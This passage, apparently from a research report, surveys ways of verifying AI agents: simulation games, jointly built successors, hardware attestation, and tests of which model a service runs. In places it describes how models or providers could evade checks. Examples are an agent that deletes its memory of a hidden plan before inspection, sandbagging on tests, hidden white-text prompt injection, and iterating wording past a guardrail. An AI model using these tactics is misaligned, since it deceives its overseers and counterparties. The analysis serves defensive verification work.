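With simulation there is an equilibrium in which they usually do business. Bobble can't cooperate every time, because Alice would then stop paying for simulations and Bobble would start to cheat. Instead, Bobble defects 7% of the time. At that rate Alice does equally well by simulating or trusting blindly, because a simulation costs her $7,000 every time and saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble defects. Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise, which makes cooperating and defecting equally profitable for Bobble. Cooperating always earns Bobble $25,000,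 while defecting earns $150,000 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

Morgan and Vardy found that even a small cost of observation can destroy the value of committing. Here the cost does less harm, and Alice keeps checking because Bobble still defects 7% of the time. If the simulation cost only $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time and her average gain would rise to $23,750. If it cost more than $20,000, she would not buy it and would walk out.

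Bobble gains more from the simulation than Alice does, so a principal can have a selfish reason to let others simulate its agent. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. The bad outcome is still possible, however. If simulation costs $7,000 and Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, she walks out without simulating, and Bobble then has no reason to change.

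In another of their examples, simulation leaves both people worse off. Two people can found a company that would bring each of them 100. The second then protects her share with a four-letter password. If the first guesses it, he ends up with 200 and she with −10. If he guesses wrong, he goes to jail, which counts as −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try, and the company goes ahead. But if he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to found the company, so both lose the 100. An agent that holds payment credentials, a client's medical file or a negotiating limit is in her position.

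The ability to simulate can also hurt the player who has it. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which the only stable outcome without simulation gives the simulator 2 and the other player 1. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium with those payoffs reversed, because the other player can now choose a move to which the simulator's best reply yields only 1. Verified commitments make threats believable in the same way.

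All of these results assume that the simulation is accurate and that the agent either can't tell it from reality or can't react to the difference. Kovařík and colleagues expect these assumptions to become harder to satisfy as agents grow more capable and situations more complicated.

A discloser would therefore prefer to reveal one conditional behaviour and keep everything else private, for instance by having the agent inspected in a sealed environment that releases only a verdict. It might also limit access. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which both players gain only if the cost of simulation is neither zero nor prohibitive. The simulated player loses if the other always simulates, and the simulator loses if she never does, so at either extreme one of them declines to play.

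### Whether AI systems will be transparent to each other

Behind these proposals lies an older dispute about whether AI systems will find it easier than people do to see what others intend.

Optimists point out that anyone who runs a copy of a system can also record every number it computes, and that an agent that wants to be trusted can help, for example by choosing a simpler design. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (another version of the essay that compared inspecting an AI system to understanding a nematode) describes how this could develop. Early advanced systems would be poor at making commitments despite their other abilities. Since agents that can make commitments get deals that others can't, these systems would have reason to redesign themselves or their successors to be easier to inspect.

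In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, one participant compares verification to airport security. A checkpoint's designers only have to make smuggling hard enough that most people prefer to travel without contraband, so they don't have to be cleverer than every smuggler. His critic replies that airport screeners know roughly what they are looking for and an airport can survive an error, whereas an agent that wrongly trusts a rival may lose everything, perhaps through a trick it never thought of. The critic has in mind the earlier case in which being cheated means losing 100 or more, so the check must be right at least 98% of the time.

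The pessimists' main argument is about how developers build AI. Leskelä observes that early discussions of AI safety often assumed elegantly designed systems with explicit goals. Recent progress has come mostly from training ever larger systems in ever more complex environments, which may produce minds as messy as brains. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino asks whether it is computationally feasible to reason about another system's code if that code is a neural network. A reply says only that superintelligent systems may eventually no longer be neural networks.

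Leskelä adds that people may be better at being credible than AI systems. Humans share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for living together, while AI systems trained separately, by different methods, may have little in common. This description fits today's language models rather poorly, since developers train them on much of the same human writing. Models from two companies also read Glass's strategy documents almost identically, though those documents were short and not written to deceive.

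Leskelä also objects that, even if every system were perfectly readable, an agent could change something in the outside world before making itself transparent. For example, it could move money to an account controlled by another program and instruct that program to act next year. If the agent then deleted its own memory of doing so, an inspector would find an honest agent with no plan to cheat.

In a standard model of war, states fight when they misjudge each other or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence. It finds both problems especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. The same difficulties would arise between two AI systems from different developers, though less severely if AI systems become better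 than people at interpreting other AI systems.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The optimists mostly describe systems that could redesign themselves, while the pessimists describe systems like those companies deploy now. A company or state deciding today whether to trust another's agent is dealing with the kind of system the pessimists describe, and reading an objective from a model's weights remains an open research problem.

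### Building a successor together

Two agents can build a new agent together to replace them both, so that neither has to prove what code it already runs. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with each knowing things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to keep managers and staff working for the owners' interests. Two AI systems could merge without that last problem by building a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. Dai thinks it would be much easier to verify the new system while building it than to prove what code an existing one is running.

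In this procedure, the two agents agree on a design for a new agent, build it at a site that both can monitor, transfer their resources to it, and shut down.

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the agent. If the two agents have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the successor maximises

U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Dai would also average the two agents' beliefs about how likely various events are.

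Suppose each agent owns 50 units of resources and spends 20 of them guarding against the other, which leaves 30 for its goals. The successor has all 100 units and nobody to guard against. If each agent's utility is the square root of the units spent on its goals, a successor that weights the two utilities equally will spend 50 units on each agent's goals, so both gain. An agent with a stronger bargaining position could negotiate a weight of about 0.55 for its utility, and the successor would then spend 60 units on its goals.

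If utilities instead rise in direct proportion to resources, any weight above one half gives the first agent everything, and a weight of exactly one half leaves the successor indifferent between all splits. One suggested remedy is to draw the weights by lottery, so that the first agent has, say, a 60% chance of getting everything. The two agents still have to bargain over the odds, and the loser gets nothing.

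Real agents may not have utility functions that anyone can write down. If a company's agent is a language model with a system prompt, somebody has to specify the company's goals before the formula has anything to average. A mistake in specifying them becomes permanent once the successor owns everything.

Joint construction best supports the second and third claims. Both sides see which program starts on the new machine, and because the successor holds the assets, its output determines what happens to them. Joint construction also largely supports the fourth claim, that nobody will replace the program, as long as neither original agent keeps access to the machine.

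The first claim is harder to establish than Dai's comparison suggests. The two agents could train a neural network together, watch every step, and still not know what objective the network has learned. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* observes that an agent can't fully understand another that is as powerful and complex as itself, and that the same difficulty arises when it builds its own successor. The side with more expertise might also deliberately introduce a flaw that the other overlooks.

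Formal proofs would help, but the tools that check them have bugs too. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for bugs in such tools and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false statement. The search led to fixes. Running independent checkers on different hardware also reduces the chance that a single bug determines the result. The two builders would still have to trust the chips, the compiler that translates the program to run on those chips, and the instruments they use to monitor the site.

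The fifth claim, that the principal has no other agent that undoes the promise, remains open. To protect whichever side transfers its resources first, the successor can act exactly as that side would until the other side transfers too. But this rule doesn't help if the second side holds back resources that the successor can't see. Suppose the first agent transfers 50 units, and the second declares and transfers 40 but hides 10. The successor divides the 90 units equally and spends 45 on each side's goals. The second agent still has its hidden 10, so it gets 55 in total and the first gets 45. It could instead spend the hidden 10 on sabotage.

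In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, one participant worries that a party could secretly build a second agent that works against the deal, or not shut down. Another answers that the successor, with the resources of both sides, would outcompete anything left over. That is plausible when the hidden share is 10 units out of 100 and the competition is economic, but the argument is weak if a small hidden force could destroy the successor with a single attack.

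Leskelä considers a less drastic project in which the agents remain separate and together build an arbitrator, a far more capable system whose only task is to judge whether each party's commitments are genuine. If several agents of similar ability build it together, none of them can easily bias it. Leskelä doubts that greater ability would be enough, and expects the arbitrator to rely partly on an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. Humans are far more capable than salamanders, for example, but no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the agents it judges improve, and the resources this takes could outweigh the gains from the deals it makes possible.

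Joint construction also conflicts with human control. Dai's later essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) points out that if people can shut an AI system down or change how it works, and their power extends to its successors, it seemingly can't merge with a system that isn't under human control in the same way. The other side would be handing its resources to something that a stranger can reprogram. Two companies could agree that any change to the successor requires consent from both, but each would then give up sole control of everything it put in. This looks realistic for a limited pool of money set aside for one deal, and much less so for a company's or a state's most capable system.

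## An agent that sends a hardware certificate with its answer

A principal can keep its agent secret, run it on servers of its choice, and still show the counterparty which program is running. To do this, it runs the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The owner can start and stop the program but can't read its memory or change it while it runs. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the loaded program. Sending that statement to a distant verifier is called remote attestation. Remote attestation mainly addresses the second of the five claims, that the code or weights shown are the ones running.

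### How remote attestation works

The statement relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash of a 15-gigabyte model identifies that exact model but reveals practically nothing about its weights.

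The signer of a message computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if even a single bit of the message has changed. Software on the machine cannot read a TEE's private key. To show that the key belongs to genuine hardware, the manufacturer signs the matching public key with its own key, sometimes through one or two intermediate keys. The verifier follows this chain back to the manufacturer's public key, the only key it needs to know in advance.

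*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a program f whose source code is public.

1. The prover loads f into the TEE, and the hardware hashes it. This hash is the measurement, m.
2. The program takes a public input x and, if needed, a secret input s, and computes a response r.
3. The program hashes the input and the response together, d = Hash(x, r), and passes d to the hardware.
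4. The hardware puts m and d into a document and signs it.
5. The prover sends the response and the document to the verifier.

The verifier then checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturer, that m equals the hash it computed from the published program, and that d equals the hash of its own question and the answer it received. The verifier can also send a random number that must appear in the new document, which stops the prover from reusing an old one.

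The hardware signs whatever value the program supplies for d. The verifier can rely on d only because m identifies the program and the program's public source code shows that it hashes the real input and response. A bug in f can therefore make a correctly signed document worthless. The secret input s appears in neither m nor d, so the prover can change it freely.

Even a flawless certificate proves only which model and rules produced an answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) designs such a system for an agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, and an appeal board checks the hashes to confirm that the agency used the declared model and rules. But an applicant can use white text on a white page to hide an instruction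 to award top marks. The system screens for such tricks, but if one gets through, the inflated score still gets a valid certificate.

A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same facts without special hardware. But proving that a particular model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by the governance team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. That is why most practical work on large models uses TEEs.

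### A chat agent that proves its safety filter ran

Suppose a developer runs a chat agent and advertises that a well-known safety filter, or guardrail, checks everything it says. Users can't confirm this, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's prompts. Jin and colleagues put the public filter inside the program f and let the developer load the agent afterwards as the secret input s. The agent can reach a language model only through f, which applies the filter to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. A user can check the certificate to confirm that this exact filter code ran, without learning anything about the agent.

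They built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves, the TEE on Amazon's cloud. To test whether tampering would be detected, they changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the certificate 100 times and the response shown to the user 100 times. Verification failed every time, as expected from how hashes and signatures work, so the tests mainly show that the implementation has no obvious mistakes.

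The delays are tolerable for a chat. Generating responses and running the filters took 25 to 38% longer than without the TEE. In one set of tests, the average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.05, though times varied widely between messages. Producing a certificate added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, or only about $140 a month. That is 18 times the price of an ordinary machine that could run the agent ($0.0104 an hour), mostly because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory.

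Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the certificate as a proof of safety, partly because the filters make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, the content filter they used, caught 54% of the unsafe content in a public test set, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. It also flagged 11% of the safe content. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a check that wrongly fails one honest agent in ten must catch 55% of cheats to deter them, so a check with Llama Guard's error rates would narrowly fail to deter them.

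Because the filter is public, a determined developer can run a private copy and try different wordings until a harmful message passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past the filter this way and then presents a valid certificate with it. The agent might also exploit a flaw in f to run its own commands inside the enclave and skip the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the secret part to text prompts, which the machine can't execute.

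The certificate also doesn't cover the language models. In the experiments, the agent calls GPT-5.1 over the internet, and Llama Guard also runs on an outside service. The certificate can show that f sent the right text to the right address and used the reply, but not which model produced the reply. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the same limit for any program that fetches outside data. In its example, a trusted computer can guarantee that a report came from a weather site, but not that the report is correct. The user therefore has to trust the two companies that supply the models, or test from outside which model is answering.

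In the Telegram version, the certificate covers the agent's response but not the user's question. The developer relays the messages and could have given the agent a different question, so a certified answer that says only "Yes, that's safe" would not show what the agent was asked. The omission matters little in the demonstration, where a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token, because the certified answer repeats the amount and the token's name.

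### Tying a test score to the model that answers

To cover the model as well, the prover has to run it inside the TEE. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) do this in *Attestable Audits* for three parties that don't trust one another. A company wants to keep its weights secret. An auditor wants to keep its test questions secret, because the company could otherwise train the model on them. A user wants to know that the model answering now is the one that passed the test.

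First, the enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes the public one in a signed attestation. Anything encrypted with that key can be read only inside the enclave, so the company and the auditor can each check the attestation and upload their secrets without revealing them to each other. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also publishes a certificate in a public log that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

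When a user later wants to talk to the model, a new enclave downloads these certificates, and the company loads the model again. The enclave hashes what it receives and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the log. Otherwise, it answers the user's encrypted prompt and attaches a certificate that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result. If the answer is harmful, the user can show a regulator that an approved model produced it.

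Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They compressed the weights to 4 bits each because the enclave had limited memory and no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs such models.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Same 4 cores, no enclave | 8 cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
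| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave slows the model by only about 10%, but it costs 2.2 times as much as using the same four cores without an enclave because it requires a machine twice the size. The lack of a GPU has a far larger effect. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU, and the enclave run costs 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7 because they compare the GPU with the four cores without an enclave. They expect a version on GPUs with TEE support to reduce the overhead to about five times.

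The method suits a principal that wants to reveal only one behaviour of its agent. Instead of a safety test, the auditor could upload simulated deals in which the agent can keep a deposit without delivering. The counterparty would learn how often the agent cheated, but wouldn't get a copy of the agent to practise on or learn the lowest price it would accept. If the agent honoured all of 300 randomly chosen deals, the counterparty could be about 95% confident that it cheats in fewer than 1% of such deals.

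That inference fails if the agent can tell a test from a real deal, and Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in tests. The design also lets a company test a compressed model and then deploy the full one, with a certificate that the compressed model was made from the full one. The accuracy figures suggest that the two sometimes answer differently. A certificate for a negotiating agent would also have to cover its system prompt and tools, not just its weights.

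### Certificates for how a model was made

A verifier may also want to know how a model was made, for example whether a company fine-tuned an approved model on approved data. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) calls this property attestation. A property is a relation between an operation, its inputs and its outputs, such as "this model is the result of fine-tuning that model on this dataset with these settings". The certificate contains hashes of the operation, inputs and outputs. A verifier that can't see the dataset looks up its hash with someone it trusts who has inspected the data. It can then link certificates into a chain, where the first shows which data went into a model and the second shows that a model with the same hash produced the agent's answer.

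Training data is often too large for the protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could swap it between the check and the training. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by hashing each record as the program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would differ each time. The researchers therefore turn each record into a large number and multiply the numbers together, which gives the same product in any order. They hash each record together with its position, so an owner who supplies record 5 when the program asks for record 2 changes the product.

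Their system runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU that both support TEEs, and the certificate covers both chips. The table compares running times with and without the hashing and certificates, both on this protected machine, so it doesn't measure the time the TEE itself adds.

| Task | Without certificate | With certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
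| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, data on disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single-prompt test | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

In the last two rows, nearly all of the extra time goes into hashing the model, which takes about 28 seconds however many prompts follow. Certification is therefore slow for one isolated answer but adds little time to a long conversation. This removes most of the overhead problem that Schnabl and colleagues had, at least for small models. The system assumes the model fits into the memory of one GPU, but the most capable models need many. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

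They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that someone who controls the machine's other software can't forge or replay a certificate, as long as the hardware works as specified. A certified recipe still doesn't reveal what the finished model will do.

### Services that customers can check

Some companies already offer services built on remote attestation, mainly to assure customers that nobody else can read their data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that run the larger models behind the AI features of iPhones, iPads and Macs. Apple explains, in text reposted on ComputerBase, that a device encrypts each request so that a server can open it only if the server's attested measurement matches a software release in a public log. Nobody can remove a release from that log without detection. When Apple announced the system in June 2024, it promised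 to publish the software of every production version (quoted in Willison, 2024). It later released tools for outsiders to examine that software (Apple, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*).

The phone does the checking automatically and its owner pays nothing extra. This avoids the problem of costly checks that Morgan and Vardy identified.

Business customers can get something similar. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes how Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, built a protected chat between a laptop and a cloud GPU in 2025. The group had to write its own software because nothing ready-made existed. Google Cloud now supplies code that lets a customer's program check a server's attestation and then encrypt prompts so that only that server can read them. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes an AI service that sends its attestations to a separate service, run by Intel,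 to be checked.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) presents a design from Anthropic's ongoing research, and Anthropic says it is too soon to predict what features might follow. Most of the software that runs the model would stay outside the protected part, where engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader would decrypt the data and pass it to the AI chips. The loader would run only code that several engineers had reviewed. A separate key server would check the loader's attestation before giving it the decryption keys.

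In the basic design, the key server checks the attestation, so a customer would still have to trust whoever runs that server. Anthropic is also exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers. That would matter much more to a counterparty, because whoever controls the keys can decide which program can act.

Two firms might agree on a 50-line program that releases a payment once a courier confirms delivery. Their bank could give the payment key only to a TEE running a program with the agreed hash. If the buyer loaded a different program, that program wouldn't have the key and couldn't pay or withdraw the money. This would cover the second and third claims, that the agreed program is running and that its output decides the action, and most of the fourth, that nobody will replace it. The buyer could still switch the machine off, so the bank would need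 an instruction for what to do if the program stops responding. The program would also have to rely on the courier's confirmation being true. A certificate from this machine can't show what another of the buyer's agents is doing, so the fifth claim would remain unverified.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

The chain of signatures ends with a manufacturer. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system depends on Intel and NVIDIA. The systems from Jin and colleagues and from Schnabl and colleagues depend on Amazon, which designs the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud it sits in. The verifier has to trust that the manufacturer built the isolation correctly, protects its signing keys, and won't certify a fake chip, even if its government orders it to.

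One remedy is to use hardware from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different TEEs, so that each party can later choose which certificate to believe. Apple does something related for the part of its service that runs in Google's data centres. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for components that could leak user data if compromised relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system.

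Running everything twice makes a leak more likely because, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, a single broken TEE is enough to leak the secrets. Suppose each of two vendors independently has a 2% chance of being compromised. A verifier that demands matching certificates from both would receive a false pair at most 0.04% of the time, but the chance that at least one machine exposes the prover's model rises from 2% to almost 4%.

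Physical access may be the most serious weakness in a deal between agents. Researchers have published successful attacks on TEEs, some of which require physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop such attacks, while Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude them from their guarantees. In its 2025 design, Anthropic relies on its computing providers to secure the data centre. Verifiers can refuse certificates from software or firmware versions with known weaknesses, but that doesn't help with deals already made.

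A TEE customer usually rents a machine and worries about its owner, but an agent's counterparty has to worry about the prover, which may own the machine and has the most to gain from a false certificate. Two companies can largely avoid this problem by running their agents in the data centre of a cloud operator that neither controls, ideally one that would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by helping either side cheat. This seems good enough for ordinary commercial deals.

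Rival states have no such operator. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but he considers none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. These ratings are largely his own judgement, but each side would clearly have reason to distrust the other's certificates. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon are all American companies. Unless the two sides develop chips for the purpose, China would have to accept signatures from firms that answer to the US government, and the United States would have to accept signatures from machines inside Chinese data centres.

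## Checking which model an online service is running

Most customers of a language model send text to a company's server through an interface called an API and get text back, without seeing the machine the model runs on. A provider that charges for a large model can save money by serving a smaller one, or by rounding the model's weights to fewer bits (quantisation). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save, such as dropping earlier parts of a conversation, cutting the model's reasoning budget or reusing its answer to a similar request. Customers can rarely detect any of these changes from a single answer.

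An agent's counterparty has the same problem, because a principal could have one model tested and then negotiate with another. The counterparty therefore needs evidence for the second of the five claims, that the code or weights shown are the ones running. A hardware certificate can supply this evidence, but only if the provider runs the model on suitable hardware.

There is good evidence that services deviate from what they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. On one of them, answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from the official models' answers to two sets of exam questions. A test can detect such a difference but can't identify its cause, which is not always fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a bug in Anthropic's service degraded its answers for weeks before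 anyone noticed.

### Comparing samples of answers

The simplest approach is to put the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and compare the answers. Because language models choose words partly at random, even two identical models give different answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore test whether both sets of answers could come from the same probability distribution. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

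MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer).

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If both sources have the same distribution of answers, the statistic is zero on average. It grows when answers resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source.

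Suppose each answer to the prompt is one word. In ten tries each, the reference copy returns "yes" eight times and "no" twice, and the service returns "yes" three times and "no" seven times. When each answer is compared with every other answer, 64% of reference pairs match, 53% of service pairs match, and 38% of pairs with one answer from each match. The MMD is 0.64 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.38, or about 0.42.

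To check whether 0.42 could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles all twenty answers into two random groups of ten and recalculates the value. About 7% of shuffles give a value of at least 0.42. This share is the p-value, and it is too high for a tester who accepts a 5% risk of false alarm to accuse the provider. With twenty answers from each source in the same proportions, the p-value falls to 0.4%.

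Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet, and collected about ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. When they substituted a different model, the test always detected the change, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three swaps in four.

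In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that changes a model's answers. The services may have changed since then, and none of them was trying to evade this test.

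*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies providers that try to pass off one model as another. Several obvious checks fail even against simple quantisation. Classifiers trained to distinguish the original model's text from the quantised model's were right about half the time, no better than chance. Llama-3 70B and its quantised version scored almost the same on a standard knowledge test, 78.2% and 77.8%. Asking the model its name reveals its family at best, and a system prompt can tell it to give a different name.

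Random mixing also defeats the MMD test. If the provider sends only one request in five to the quantised model, the test flags it about as rarely as it flags an honest provider, because the MMD is a squared distance. Replacing a fifth of the answers moves the average a fifth of the way, which shrinks the statistic to one twenty-fifth of its value under full replacement. The tester can compensate with many more samples, and the provider gives up four fifths of its savings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses mixing with a test that estimates the share of diverted requests, and reports results on 16 models from ten families.

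Some APIs also return the probability of each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest signal available from software alone, since even quantisation shifts them. But many providers withhold them, and the checker needs the original weights for comparison. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

This last trick matters most between agents, because a counterparty may care about a single deal, while a customer who receives thousands of answers cares about the average. A sample of earlier answers, like a track record of small trades, is weak evidence about one large contract, since the principal could switch models for it.

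### Recomputing some of the answers

A verifier that has the model's weights can check an answer by running the model on the same prompt. This takes less time than generating the answer, because a model generates tokens one at a time but a verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this is often three to five times as fast.

The verifier can't demand an identical answer. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the chip and on how many other requests the chip is handling. These differences occasionally change a token, and with it the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on one prompt, always choosing the most likely token, gave 80 different answers.

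*TOPLOC* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing numbers computed inside the model instead of the words it outputs. While answering, the provider records the largest values in the model's last hidden layer and encodes them in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes the values and accepts small differences. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model partly on computers its organisers did not control, used TOPLOC to check contributors' work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. The organisers could check random batches, reward valid ones and penalise invalid ones. If faking a batch saves a contributor $1 and getting caught costs $50, checking slightly more than one batch in 50 makes faking unprofitable.

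TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its developers' tests, with no false alarms, but Karvonen and colleagues argue that its single tolerance for all models is too loose to detect quantisation. Their more serious objection for a counterparty is that the record shows only that the model produces these internal values when given this text. A provider could write the text itself, run the model over it and submit a record that passes the check, even if the model would never have generated that text.

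Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words. A model gives each possible next token a score. A common way to choose one is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total. If both sides know the seed, the short number from which the computer generates its random numbers, the verifier can repeat the draw. Karvonen and colleagues then calculate

δ = (highest total in the verifier's calculation) − (total of the token the provider sent).

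Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.30 for "accept", 2.25 for "reject" and 0.70 for "wait". If the provider sent "accept", δ is 0. If it sent "reject", δ is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it sent "wait", δ is 1.60, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. One token with a large δ is weak evidence, so the verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted machines.

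In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the average for a model quantised to 4 bits was higher than an honest provider's in more than 99.9% of comparisons. Small changes are harder to detect when honest providers use different chips, because the verifier has to tolerate more variation. On one model, the method had difficulty detecting a slight increase in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

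Since 300 tokens are enough to judge an answer, mixing answers from a quantised model with genuine ones no longer protects a provider much. If the provider uses the quantised model for one answer in five and the verifier checks 20 answers at random, the verifier has an almost 99% chance of checking at least one quantised answer. After the deal, a counterparty can also check the one answer that matters. The provider must not choose the seed alone, because it could generate 1,000 genuine answers from 1,000 seeds and send the one that suits it best.

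The main obstacle is that the verifier needs the model's weights, the random seed, and the full conversation, including any hidden system prompt. The check works for open models, whose weights anyone can download. To allow it, the owner of a private negotiating agent would have to give the other side a copy to practise on. An auditor that both sides trust could hold the copy instead.

### Recording the work and checking parts of it later

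*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check recomputed work without receiving the weights. AFTUNE covers both answering prompts and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's data. The provider does the main work on ordinary machines and keeps a record, which a TEE later checks in small pieces.

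A neural network processes its input in layers, each passing numbers to the next. AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks, for example four layers over eight training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes, so it can't change the record later. The customer picks some blocks to check. For each one, a TEE at the provider's site confirms that the saved numbers match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for rounding. Each block's output is the next block's input, so if the provider falsifies only one block, its numbers won't match those of its neighbors.

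If a provider falsifies 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten at random, the chance of detection is about 65%. If it falsifies only one, the chance falls to 1%. The customer should therefore choose blocks according to the kind of fraud it wants to catch. Serving a different model affects every layer, so checking one block per answer is enough to catch it. Poisoned training data enters at the first layer, so checking the first block of each training step catches it. The customer has to keep its choices secret until the provider has sent all its hashes, preferably by starting the checks only after training has finished.

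Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B took 11 to 28% longer with AFTUNE, depending on block size. The records for 2,048 training examples took up 179 to 304 gigabytes, and checking a block took between half a minute and two minutes. When a model answers prompts using bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding errors in honest runs are so large that the tolerance for them leaves room for an attack. A 32-bit format makes the errors at least a thousand times smaller but doubles the memory the model needs.

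The customer still has to trust the TEE, and the provider must have published a hash of the original model. Even a perfect record of the fine-tuning wouldn't correct any dishonesty already present in that model.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (the computation that turns a prompt into an answer) needs neither a copy of the weights nor trusted hardware. The provider first commits to the weights. In simplified form, it divides them into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains. It publishes this last hash, the root, before the deal. Changing a single weight would change the root.

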